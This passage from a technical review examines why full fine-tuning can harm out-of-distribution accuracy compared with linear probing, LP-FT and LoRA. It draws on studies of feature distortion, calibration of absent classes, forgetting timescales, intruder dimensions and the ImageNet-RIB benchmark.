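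Probing's lead over full fine-tuning stayed above 20 points on DomainNet but shrank to about half a point on STL. On the satellite images, full fine-tuning overtook probing, 40.2% to 37.1%. So a poor choice of settings explains much of the damage on some tasks and very little on others. The theory's stronger claim, that no point along the fine-tuning path does as well as probing, fails on the satellite images. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the pre-trained features were weak for those images, in which case the theory doesn't guarantee an advantage for probing.

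### Weaker pre-trained features

They tested the role of feature quality more directly by repeating the Living-17 experiment with a network pretrained with MoCo-v1, the earlier version of the method. The network's features gave about 10% worse accuracy on ImageNet.

| Base model on Living-17 | Method | In-distribution (%) | Out-of-distribution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | Full fine-tuning | 96 | 71 |
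| MoCo-v1 | Linear probing | 92 | 66 |
| MoCo-v2 | Full fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.8 |
| MoCo-v2 | Linear probing | 96.5 | 82.2 |

With the weaker features, full fine-tuning did better than probing on both measures. This reversal is good evidence that probing needs good features, although it comes from one pair of networks on one task.

Switching from MoCo-v1 to the better base model, MoCo-v2, still raised out-of-distribution accuracy with both methods, by about 7 points with full fine-tuning and about 16 with probing. Full fine-tuning lost its lead because it improved less, as it does in the two-input example when imperfect features put too little weight on the uncovered axis.

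### A study that found little difference

A study from the previous year seems to contradict these results. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, report that robustness during fine-tuning depends little on whether training updates all layers or only the last. They measure effective robustness, which is different from accuracy on shifted data. Across ordinary image classifiers, accuracy on an original test set predicts accuracy on a shifted one very closely. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

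ρ = acc_out − β(acc_in),

where β(acc_in) is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with the same in-distribution accuracy would have.

Andreassen and colleagues compared fine-tuning all layers with training only the last layer in six networks, from the small AlexNet to the much deeper ResNet-152. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, given a new random head, and then trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10.1 as the shifted test set. With both methods, effective robustness rose early in training, peaked, and then faded as accuracy approached its final level. Full fine-tuning reached higher final accuracy, but effective robustness during training was about the same for both methods.

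CIFAR-10.1 is also the test set on which Kumar and colleagues found the largest advantage for full fine-tuning, so it is possible to put their results on the same scale. For this test set, the prediction is

ln(β/(1 − β)) = 0.8318 · ln(acc_in/(1 − acc_in)) − 0.4736.

With full fine-tuning, Kumar and colleagues got 97.3% on CIFAR-10. The formula then predicts 92.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and the actual figure was 92.3%. Their probed network got 91.8% on CIFAR-10, for which the formula predicts 82.3% on CIFAR-10.1, and the actual figure was 82.7%. Effective robustness is therefore about −0.2 points for full fine-tuning and +0.4 for probing. The two methods differ by almost ten points in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 but by only about 0.6 points in effective robustness, so the two studies agree on the one shift they both tested in this way.

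The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Probing did worse than full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 but better on the shifted images from STL, so its effective robustness must be higher for any baseline that rises with in-distribution accuracy. The same holds for most of the large shifts that Kumar and colleagues studied. The more important difference is that Andreassen and colleagues compared the two kinds of training only on a near replica of the training data, where distortion should have little visible effect according to the theory.

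Their two versions also differed in other settings. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times higher, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), randomly cropped and flipped images, and about fifteen times as many steps. Comparing models at equal in-distribution accuracy corrects for some of this, but a difference of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

Another of their results is harder to explain by feature distortion. They took pre-trained Big Transfer models, a family of large image networks from Google, and trained only the head on ImageNet. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 vanished by the end of training, even though the features never changed. They also show that a CLIP model has high effective robustness in zero-shot use but none after linear probing. Fitting a head to one dataset can therefore remove this kind of robustness without distorting the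 features. In most of these runs, accuracy on the shifted data kept rising even as the model lost its lead over ordinary models.

Andreassen and colleagues also tried two remedies that bear on the mechanism. First, they avoided a random head by mapping the CIFAR-10 classes to ImageNet classes and keeping the pre-trained head. Second, they mixed ImageNet images back into training. Fine-tuning lowered a ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39% without these images, but only to 63% with them. Neither remedy preserved effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1. The first result is weaker evidence about random heads than it seems, again because the shift is so small. The second suggests that preventing forgetting need not make a model more robust on the new task.

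### Brain recordings

Most of this evidence concerns photographs, but Kokate, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on EEG, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, in *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice*. They applied five pre-trained models, with 5 million to 157 million weights, to five tasks, including recognising imagined movements and screening for depression. Electrode positions differ between datasets, so they also compared five ways of converting a recording into the form a model requires. This gave 109 conditions, each with a frozen and a fully fine-tuned version.

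Full fine-tuning scored more than one point below the frozen network in 28 of the 109 conditions, about a quarter. The losses were concentrated in certain models. EEGPT, with 25 million weights, lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, with an average change of −5.1 points. CBraMod, with 5 million weights, gained in 19 of 25, with an average change of +5.9 points. Both models accept any arrangement of electrodes, so that flexibility does not explain the difference. BENDR, the largest model, gained in all 15 of its conditions, by 17 points on average, but its frozen features had performed no better than chance, so fine-tuning had little to damage.

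EEGPT's worst losses were on a four-class task of imagined movement, where its accuracy fell from 53.6% to 34.0%, and a six-class task of clinical events, where it fell from 35.2% to 19.5%. Guessing on the six-class task would give 16.7%. Kokate and colleagues attribute the losses to the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe, but they infer this from accuracy and did not measure how the features changed. They also didn't try LP-FT or LoRA, so it is unknown whether a better starting head or a smaller set of trained weights would have prevented the losses.

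The learning rate is at least as plausible a cause. Kokate and colleagues used a single rate for full fine-tuning in all five models, and a rate that suits CBraMod could be too high for EEGPT. The near-chance results point toward the learning rate. Feature distortion, as the theory describes it, leaves a model that fits the fine-tuning data but fails on data that differs from it. In several of the tasks the test data came from different people, which is a real shift, but a model that had learned the task should still do noticeably better than guessing.

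They argue against one rival explanation, that the new electrode mapping interferes with the network's own way of combining electrodes. EEGPT's largest losses occurred when it used its built-in electrode handling, with no external mapping. However, they also report that this built-in handling includes a projection trained on the new task, so a new layer at the input could have contributed to the losses, as well as the new head at the output.

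### Blocking gradients in robot models

Robotics provides a closer test of the claim that a new, untrained component causes the damage. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Developers usually build one by adding a movement-generating module to a pre-trained vision-language model, which connects images with text. This module starts with random weights, like a new head, but is far larger. In π0, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, the module has 300 million weights and the pre-trained language network has two billion. During training, gradients from errors in the movements pass through the new module into the pre-trained network.

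*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) blocks the gradients that would flow from the new module into the pre-trained network. The module reads the network through attention, by comparing its own queries Q_a with the network's keys K_b and using the results to weight the network's values V_b. The paper replaces K_b and V_b with sg(K_b) and sg(V_b), where sg (stop-gradient) leaves the numbers unchanged but treats them as constants when computing gradients. The module can still use the network's keys and values, but its errors can't change the network.

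Unlike a frozen network, the pre-trained network still learns, through a separate task of predicting the robot's movements as a sequence of tokens, much as it would predict text. Driess and colleagues also train it on ordinary vision-language data, such as image captions and questions about pictures. They call the method knowledge insulation.

With the pre-trained network completely frozen, the robot scored 0%. The network had never learned from robot data, and its features did not contain what the new module needed. Freezing helps only if the features are already good enough for the task. This condition also decided the MoCo comparison, but the robot result is a more extreme case.

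Driess and colleagues tested the effect of the gradients most directly with a version called joint training, which differs from knowledge insulation only in letting the gradients through. In one task, the robot had to open a kitchen drawer, put objects into it and close it, in a room it had not seen in training. Joint training did worse than knowledge insulation on this task and had trouble following the instructions. When the task was to clear a table, joint training did well with training data from one type of robot, but completed less of the task with data from many types. The researchers ran only ten attempts per task for each model, so small differences between versions are not reliable.

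Adding vision-language data partly substituted for blocking the gradients. With this data, the jointly trained model could also follow instructions well, and removing the data hurt that model more than it hurt the model with blocked gradients. This fits the idea that gradients from the new module overwrite existing abilities, since training on the old tasks would restore them. It also fits a more general explanation, that any training on robot data causes forgetting and the source of the gradients matters less.

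Another comparison supports the new-module explanation more specifically. Driess and colleagues tested a design that generates movements with the pre-trained weights and adds only small new layers to convert movements to and from the network's internal format. It followed instructions better than π0, which has many more untrained weights. But the two designs differ in other ways, and Driess and colleagues did not test a version that first trains the new module on a frozen network and then lets its gradients update the pre-trained weights. That test, the counterpart of LP-FT, would show whether the random starting weights are the problem or whether the gradients do harm even when they come from a trained module.

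The insulated model's faster training probably comes mostly from the token prediction task rather than from blocking the gradients. On the table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. But π0-FAST, a version that predicts only movement tokens and has no separate module, learned as quickly as the insulated model. Training on both kinds of output takes about 20% more computation, but the faster learning more than offsets this.

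The gains in success rate are less clear on standard benchmarks. On DROID, which consists of real-world tabletop tasks, Driess and colleagues report scores of 0.55 for the insulated model, 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST, each ±0.09. On four parts of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the insulated model averaged 94.3% after training on many robots, and π0 averaged 94.2%. A version of the insulated model trained only on LIBERO data scored slightly below π0 on all four parts. The method seems to help most when the robot must follow an instruction in an unfamiliar setting, and LIBERO may not test this enough to show the benefit.

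### Later use of knowledge insulation

Gradient blocking has since spread to other robot models. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) lists π0.6, a later model in the π0 family, as one example, and compares gradient blocking with two other ways to protect the pre-trained network. Freezing the network avoids the damage but prevents the network and the new module from adapting to each other. Two-phase training, used for an intermediate model called π0.5, teaches the network to predict movement tokens before the new module is added.

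In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model for laboratory work, such as pouring liquids and heating beakers, using token training in a first phase and gradient blocking in a second. In simulation, the model succeeded in 71.1% of attempts in-distribution and 70.0% out-of-distribution, against 63.3% and 63.2% for π0, the next best model. They say that letting the gradients through made the pre-trained network's representations less reliable. The comparison with π0 can't confirm this, because the two models also differ in base model and training data. It also doesn't suggest that blocking gradients protects against the shift they tested, since π0's success rate fell less than LabVLA's out-of-distribution.

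### Why freezing might help

A frozen network keeps its features, but it also trains far fewer weights, which could reduce overfitting. LP-FT trains all the weights, so its results are evidence against overfitting as the main explanation. Kumar and colleagues compared LP-FT with ordinary full fine-tuning when both had 97.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On STL, LP-FT scored 90.2% and ordinary full fine-tuning scored 81.8%. Both methods had the same number of trainable weights and the same in-distribution accuracy, so the difference must come from the path training took.

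Other ways of limiting changes to the features also raised out-of-distribution accuracy on Living-17 compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. A learning rate ten times higher for the head raised it by 2.7 points, and a penalty on moving the weights away from their pre-trained values raised it by 2.3. Freezing the network and training a second one beside it raised it by 3.3 points but lowered in-distribution accuracy. LP-FT raised it by 4.9 points. The theory predicts the benefit of a higher learning rate for the head, but all these results would also follow from a simpler rule, that a network does better on shifted data the less its features move. Feature distortion also requires the features to move unevenly.

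The learning rate also complicates the comparison, especially on ImageNet. Kumar and colleagues tried rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 for full fine-tuning, and from 0.00001 to 0.0001 for the second stage of LP-FT. They had found on other datasets that LP-FT works best with smaller steps, and they report that the choice of rate made little difference to the comparison. But Hwang and colleagues later found that a rate a hundred times smaller, together with a different optimiser, removed most of the damage to CLIP-style models on similar test sets. Gentler settings for full fine-tuning might therefore have narrowed the large gaps on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

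Image augmentation is a less likely explanation. Of the three methods, only full fine-tuning used randomly cropped and flipped images on ImageNet, but removing this augmentation made it perform worse on both kinds of data.

LP-FT can be less accurate than probing on out-of-distribution data. With the two CLIP models on Living-17, it scored 77.0% and 86.1% out-of-distribution, compared with 78.6% and 87.6% for probing. Some of the loss could come from feature distortion in LP-FT's second stage, or from the head fitting the fine-tuning data, which can reduce effective robustness even when the features are frozen. Accuracy alone can't separate these causes, because either would produce the same small drop.

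## Measurements of weights and features before and after fine-tuning

When accuracy falls after full fine-tuning, the features may have deteriorated, or the head may be making poor use of features that are still good. To tell these apart, researchers compare the network's features and weights before and after fine-tuning.

### How far the features move

Kumar and colleagues passed the same images through a network before and after fine-tuning and measured how far each image's features had moved, as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. Their theory predicts that features move further for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution ones, and that they move much less in LP-FT, which starts from a trained head. The average distances on four of their datasets were:

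| Dataset | Full fine-tuning, in-distribution | Full fine-tuning, out-of-distribution | LP-FT, in-distribution | LP-FT, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 0.0188 | 0.0167 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |
| Entity-30 | 0.0305 | 0.0260 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| DomainNet | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.0487 | 0.0562 | 0.0057 | 0.0054 |

On CIFAR-10, the fifth dataset they measured, the differences also had the predicted sign. Full fine-tuning on the satellite images is the only exception.

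LP-FT changed the in-distribution features less than full fine-tuning did, by a factor of about 9 on the satellite images, 17 on Living-17 and 1,000 on DomainNet. The better starting head is the obvious explanation, but LP-FT also tended to work best with smaller learning rates, which may have contributed.

The difference between the two kinds of image is harder to interpret. On Living-17 it is about 13%, far more than the measurement error of 0.0001. In the linear model, features in uncovered directions don't move at all, but a test input that lies only partly in those directions can show a difference this small and still have a sizeable prediction error. In the two-input example, all the training data lies along the first axis. If a test input of length 1 has a component of 0.89 along that axis, its feature moves 89% as far as that of a training input of the same length, which matches the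 ratio on Living-17. Its component along the uncovered axis is 0.46, and full fine-tuning from a head of 0 predicts 1.44 for it instead of 1.80, an error of 20%.

The 13% gap is consistent with feature distortion but is weak evidence for it. The same gap could occur without any error, because a distance doesn't show whether the features moved in a harmful direction. For example, doubling every feature would move them a long way, but halving the head's weights would undo the effect. The gap also doesn't match the harm across datasets. On the satellite images, the out-of-distribution features moved more than the in-distribution ones, and full fine-tuning still did 4.6 points worse than probing. On Living-17, the ratio of in-distribution to out-of-distribution change was about the same for LP-FT as for full fine-tuning, but LP-FT was more accurate.

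### Fine-tuning on only some of the classes

A better test is whether a classifier could still use the features. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* and concluded that fine-tuning often improves features even for classes missing from the fine-tuning data. They fully fine-tuned networks that could already recognise a full set of classes, using images in a new style from only about half of those classes. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy on the remaining classes, which they call absent, fell from 23.8% to 3.5%, while accuracy on the fine-tuning classes rose from 23.5% to 81.3%.

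A nearest-class-mean classifier was used to test the features without the head. It averages the features of some held-out images from each class, including the absent ones, and assigns each test image to the class with the nearest average. By this measure, fine-tuning improved the features for absent classes on all three benchmarks, even though the network's own accuracy on those classes fell by 15 to 40 points.

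They located the damage by splitting the network's probability for an absent class c into two factors:

p(c | x) = p(absent | x) × p(c | x, absent).

The network's ability to choose among the absent classes, which have no examples in the fine-tuning data, held up or improved. But p(absent | x), the probability that the image belongs to any absent class, collapsed. Training lowers the scores of these classes, and there are no examples to raise them. It changes their head weights in nearly the same direction, which largely preserves the differences between them.

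Suppose a network has been trained to recognize four classes and is then trained only on cats and dogs. The softmax function turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For a picture of a truck, the scores might be as follows.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Bus | p(absent) | p(truck), if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 88% | 73% |
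| After fine-tuning | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 8% | 82% |
| After adding 3 to absent classes | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 3 | 64% | 82% |

After fine-tuning, the network classifies the truck as a cat, although it separates trucks from buses better. Calibration adds a constant γ to the scores of all absent classes. With γ = 3, "truck" has the highest score again, and its lead over "bus" is unchanged. But calibration also raises the "truck" score for pictures of cats. If a cat picture scores 6 for "cat" and 2 for "truck", the classification is still correct with γ = 3 but wrong with γ = 5.

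A developer without images of the absent classes has to estimate γ. Mai and colleagues tried two methods that need only the fine-tuning data. One uses the average gap between the scores of incorrect fine-tuning classes and those of absent classes. The other treats some fine-tuning classes as absent and chooses γ to balance accuracy between the two groups. They also chose γ using the test data, to see how well calibration could work at best. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the absent classes, then on the fine-tuning classes. VTAB is a varied collection of image tasks, and Office-Home has 65 object classes in four visual styles.

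| | ImageNet-R and Sketch (%) | VTAB (%) | Office-Home (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.8 / 23.5 | 57.4 / 59.3 | 65.5 / 61.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.5 / 81.3 | 39.1 / 86.4 | 22.4 / 88.3 |
| γ from the score gap | 30.5 / 80.3 | 48.2 / 85.3 | 44.9 / 87.7 |
| γ from pretend-absent classes | 54.0 / 60.1 | 67.8 / 47.1 | 63.1 / 82.3 |
| γ from the test data | 47.6 / 73.6 | 62.8 / 75.6 | 66.9 / 79.1 |
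| Fine-tuning on all classes | 69.8 / 72.4 | 81.3 / 79.8 | 82.9 / 81.2 |

With the best γ, the fine-tuned network does better than the base model on both groups of classes in every column. Adding a constant could not produce this improvement if fine-tuning had ruined the features. The practical estimates of γ are less reliable. Estimating it from the score gap leaves absent-class accuracy below the base model's on VTAB and Office-Home. The other method overcorrects on VTAB, where accuracy over all classes falls from 62.8% without calibration to 57.4%.

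Fine-tuning improves the features less, and can make them worse, when the fine-tuning classes are few or similar to one another. On Office-Home, training on 25 random classes raised nearest-class-mean accuracy among the classes absent from fine-tuning by 3.1 points, but training on five similar classes lowered it by 7.4 points.

The optimiser matters too. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent, which applies the same learning rate to every weight. Mai and colleagues scored each Office-Home network on both accuracies across all values of γ. The base model scored about 0.5. At ten times the default learning rate, networks trained with gradient descent still scored about 0.6, but those trained with Adam and the four other adaptive optimisers all scored less than 0.1, so no choice of γ can fix those networks. With a small enough learning rate and little weight decay (a steady pull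 of the weights towards zero), the adaptive optimisers did about as well as gradient descent.

Mai and colleagues also test a different shift from Kumar and colleagues, using test images that share the fine-tuning images' style but not their classes. Kumar and colleagues mostly keep the classes and change the style or source. Both groups start from the fact that, in a linear network, training changes an input's features only to the extent that the input overlaps with the training inputs. Kumar and colleagues consider inputs with little overlap, whose features barely change, whereas Mai and colleagues consider inputs with a lot of overlap. For example, a sketch of a truck has much in common with a sketch of a cat, so fine-tuning on the cat can also adapt the truck's features to sketches.

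The two findings are therefore compatible. Every class in DomainNet appears in the fine-tuning data, so there are no absent classes whose scores need raising, and calibration does not fix the losses there.

### Abilities that are hidden and abilities that are lost

Experiments with networks that learn several tasks in turn suggest that the features retain only some of what a network seems to forget. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a network scored 0% on its first task after learning later ones. Training a new linear head on the frozen features raised accuracy to 41.5%, about three quarters of the original 54.8%. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports that a linear map from the new features to the old ones restored most, but not all, of the first-task accuracy on two small image benchmarks. Retraining the head may overstate how much survived, because the new head learns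 from labelled examples and could score above 0% even on features from a network that had never seen the task.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the two kinds of forgetting happen at different times. They pre-trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar with several levels. In their main experiment, each symbol could expand into any of six pairs of lower-level symbols, all with the same meaning. The fine-tuning data used only three of the six. A model fine-tuned on this data should stop producing the other three, but it doesn't have to stop understanding them.

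The share of deleted pairs in the model's output soon fell from half to nearly zero. To test whether the model still understood deleted pairs, Luo and colleagues swapped a pair in the input for a deleted one with the same meaning and compared the features. The features stayed almost identical for orders of magnitude more training steps than the model took to stop producing deleted pairs, then began to diverge. At about the same time, the model got worse at predicting text that followed deleted pairs.

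The two delays depend differently on the learning rate η:

time until the output changes ∝ 1/η,
time until the features deteriorate ∝ 1/η².

Halving the learning rate, η, doubles the time until the output changes and quadruples the time until the features deteriorate. Luo and colleagues explain this by how the optimiser, Adam, takes steps of roughly size η however large the gradient is. If the gradient keeps moving a weight in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the direction varies randomly, the steps partly cancel and the weight moves only about η√t. They therefore attribute the early change in output to a consistent gradient and the later damage to accumulated noise. When they altered the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already unlikely, the features deteriorated on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause.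 A penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights delayed or prevented the damage.

A similar separation appeared in a model pre-trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its features for French deteriorated only after step 100. If French text returned to the training data before the features deteriorated, the model recovered its French immediately. If the text returned later, the model relearned French much more slowly. In larger models that write code, the separation appeared only in some cases.

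This may explain why Mai and colleagues found intact features despite evidence of real loss elsewhere, since short or gentle training may change the output but stop before the features are damaged. However, random drift is a different mechanism from feature distortion, because it doesn't require a new head and can erode features even when the average gradient doesn't tend to change them.

### Attention drift and representation drift in CLIP

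Two fine-tuned models can perform about equally well on the new task but differ greatly in how much they have forgotten. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) looked for an internal measurement that could detect this difference without labelled test data. Xia adapted a CLIP image model to EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land use, and to photographs of pet breeds. Xia measured forgetting as the loss of zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where the base model scored 61.3%.

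The original hypothesis was that forgetting shows up in attention, which determines how much each patch of an image contributes to the model's summary of it. Xia measured the entropy of the attention weights,

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the share of attention on patch j. Entropy is high when attention spreads over many patches and low when it concentrates on a few. The main alternative was centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares how similar a set of images are to one another in the features before and after training. A value of 1 means that these similarities have not changed. CKA ignores rotations and uniform rescaling of the features, so it avoids one weakness of the plain distances that Kumar and colleagues used.

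For the EuroSAT settings that did best on validation data, the results were:

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on EuroSAT | 97.2% | 95.2% |
| Share of CIFAR-100 zero-shot accuracy retained | 41.2% | 86.4% |
| Change in attention entropy | +0.99% | +0.98% |
| CKA with the base model | 0.802 | 0.900 |

Full fine-tuning scored two points higher than LoRA on EuroSAT but left CIFAR-100 accuracy at about 25%, compared with 53% for LoRA. The change in attention was almost the same for both methods, so it did not indicate the difference in accuracy.

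The same pattern holds across all 48 main runs, which covered both methods, both datasets and four learning rates. Retained accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.960 with CKA but only 0.361 with the change in attention entropy, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the runs. CKA after the first of six passes over the data predicted the final loss just as well, with a correlation of 0.959. On two further datasets, of textures and traffic signs, the correlations were 0.952 for CKA and 0.311 for the change in attention entropy.

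Attention does not work as a general measure because it changes in different directions on different tasks. It tended to spread out for textures and land use, where the evidence covers the whole image, and to concentrate for pets and traffic signs, where the answer depends on a single object. Within one dataset and method, it correlated closely with forgetting, but the correlation was positive in some cases and negative in others.

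CKA did only slightly better than simpler measures, such as the distance the weights had moved, and the study had too few distinct settings to establish that CKA was better. It also computed CKA on images from the new task rather than on the photographs where accuracy fell, so it doesn't test whether features move unevenly. Zero-shot accuracy depends on matching image features to text features from a frozen network. If training rotated the image features, accuracy would collapse without any loss of information, but CKA would stay the same.

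Xia also averaged the encoder weights of the fully fine-tuned EuroSAT model with those of the base model. This raised retained accuracy from 43.9% to 90.8%, and the averaged model scored 94.5% on EuroSAT. The result shows that most of the loss is reversible if the original weights are available, but it doesn't show that the change in features caused the loss.

### New directions in the weight matrices

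The weights themselves provide another kind of evidence, which does not depend on the choice of test images. A singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each part of a matrix's singular value decomposition takes the input's component along one direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along a direction uᵢ. These directions are called singular vectors, and those with the largest singular values generally affect the matrix's output most.

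Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, decomposed each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They compared the ten strongest singular vectors of the new matrix with all those of the old one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call a new vector an intruder dimension if its similarity to every old vector is below a chosen threshold. Intruder dimensions are possible even though the old vectors span the whole space, because a new vector can overlap slightly with each of them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its highest similarity to any old vector can be as low as 1/64.

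LoRA produced intruder dimensions in RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on six classification tasks, and in LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-weight language model fine-tuned on code and maths. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them in either model, and instead made small adjustments to the existing singular vectors. Intruder dimensions became rarer at high LoRA ranks. At rank 2,048, the LLaMA2 model fine-tuned on maths had none and closely resembled the fully fine-tuned one.

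Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, attribute the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning to how widely each spreads its update. From the singular values of the original matrix, they calculate how strong a single new direction must be to appear as an intruder. LoRA concentrates its update in at most r directions, which often exceed this threshold. Full fine-tuning spread the update over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the strongest new direction was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to appear as an intruder. Spreading an update evenly over 385 directions makes each about 20 times weaker than if the whole update lay in one direction. Something else must account for the rest of the shortfall, such as a smaller update or one that partly follows the matrix's existing main directions.

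Intruders cause forgetting in LoRA models. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a LLaMA2 model fine-tuned on maths at rank 256 and shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking ordinary singular vectors of similar size increased forgetting. The number of intruders had a rank correlation with forgetting of 0.971 across their RoBERTa runs at different learning rates and 0.59 in LLaMA2.

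Intruder dimensions can't explain why full fine-tuning causes forgetting, since it produces almost none. In most of the comparisons, full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA, even when the two were equally accurate on the new task. LoRA forgot more at high learning rates, and also when RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row and LoRA added new intruders with each one. A model can therefore forget a good deal even when full fine-tuning preserves the main directions of its weight matrices. Many small changes across hundreds of directions and dozens of layers may add up to a large change in the features that isn't visible in the strongest singular vectors of each matrix.

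### Simple features and familiar ones

A model can also do badly on shifted data because of the features it comes to rely on, even if none of them has deteriorated. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning has a strong bias towards simple features, whatever the new task, while LoRA favours features that were already common in the pre-training data. The paper calls LoRA's preference similarity bias.

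Suppose that an animal's shape and the background colour both predict its species in the fine-tuning images. If full fine-tuning is biased towards simple features, it would favour the colour, which stops predicting the species when the backgrounds change. LoRA would do better if shape was the more common feature in pre-training, but worse if background colour was. Full fine-tuning could therefore do worse than LoRA on shifted data even without feature distortion, and could do better on a task where the familiar feature is the misleading one.

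Similarity bias is compatible with the intruder dimensions. LoRA can add new directions to the weights and still tend to reuse old features, because a new direction in a weight matrix can amplify a combination of features that the network already computes.

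## Experiments that vary the amount of pre-training

To test whether more pre-training makes full fine-tuning more harmful, researchers fine-tune several base models that differ in their pre-training and compare the results. The main evidence comes from image classifiers trained on datasets of very different sizes, and from language models saved at successive points in one pre-training run.

### ImageNet-RIB

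Hwang and colleagues found their reversal between two CLIP models on ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark that they built from eight variants of ImageNet. Besides ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it includes ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual poses and settings), ImageNet-C (photographs with added noise, blur or bad weather) and two sets of photographs that software has turned into cartoons and drawings. They fine-tune a model on one variant, test it on the other seven, and subtract the accuracy it had on those seven before. After doing this for every choice of fine-tuning set, they average the changes:

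change = (1/8) Σᵢ (1/7) Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Aᵢⱼ − A₀ⱼ).

Here Aᵢⱼ is the accuracy on variant j after fine-tuning on variant i, and A₀ⱼ is the accuracy on variant j before fine-tuning.

In the main experiments, every model had already been trained on ordinary ImageNet, whatever its original pre-training, and it kept the 1,000-class head from that training. Full fine-tuning then made ten passes over the new data, using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. The results below are for one architecture, ViT-B/16, with accuracies averaged over the eight variants. AugReg is a recipe of image augmentation and regularisation.

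| Pre-training data | Images | Accuracy before (%) | Change | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K + AugReg | 1.3 million, labelled | 42.7 | +1.3 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million, labelled | 50.1 | −0.1 | 50.0 |
| ImageNet-21K + AugReg | 14 million, labelled | 57.8 | −5.5 | 52.3 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million, captioned | 60.6 | −38.0 | 22.6 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion, captioned | 61.5 | −38.1 | 23.4 |

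The two models that were best before fine-tuning scored about 20 points lower afterward than the one with the least pre-training. Random variation can't explain the gap, since repeating the runs with three seeds changed the averages by only about a tenth of a point.

The models in the table with the most data also learned from captions rather than labels, so the effects of data amount and label type are hard to separate. A comparison within the CLIP family separates them better. Hwang and colleagues took CLIP models with a slightly coarser architecture, ViT-B/32, skipped the round of ImageNet training, and used the zero-shot classifier built from captions as the head.

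| Pre-training data (ViT-B/32 CLIP) | Accuracy before (%) | Change | Accuracy after (%) | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-100M | 38.6 | −7.3 | 31.3 | 19% |
| LAION-400M | 42.6 | −23.8 | 18.8 | 56% |
| LAION-2B | 48.7 | −33.0 | 15.7 | 68% |

With these settings, more captioned images meant a larger loss and a lower final accuracy. The loss for LAION-100M may be overstated, because its reported starting accuracy on the drawings, 44.5%, looks like a copying error. That figure is identical to its accuracy on ImageNetV2 and far above what the two stronger models scored on the drawings.

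CLIP models built on ResNet-50 show a similar pattern. Two models pre-trained on 12 million and 15 million captioned images lost 7.1 and 2.6 percentage points respectively, while OpenAI's model, pre-trained on 400 million, lost 24.1. The two smaller-data models started at only 21.4% and 15.3%, so neither could have lost 24.1 points, but they also lost a smaller share of their starting scores than OpenAI's model did.

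### Starting accuracy does not set the damage

Starting accuracy can't explain the gap between the OpenAI model and the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg, because they start less than three points apart. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that Google trained with a different loss function, is a second counterexample. Its zero-shot accuracy on the eight variants averages 60.6%, compared with 53.5% for the ViT-B/16 CLIP model from LAION-2B. Yet SigLIP lost 21.3 points, ending at 39.3%, while the CLIP model lost 37.4 points, ending at 16.1%. SigLIP's successor, SigLIP2, started at 59.3% and lost 25.7 points.

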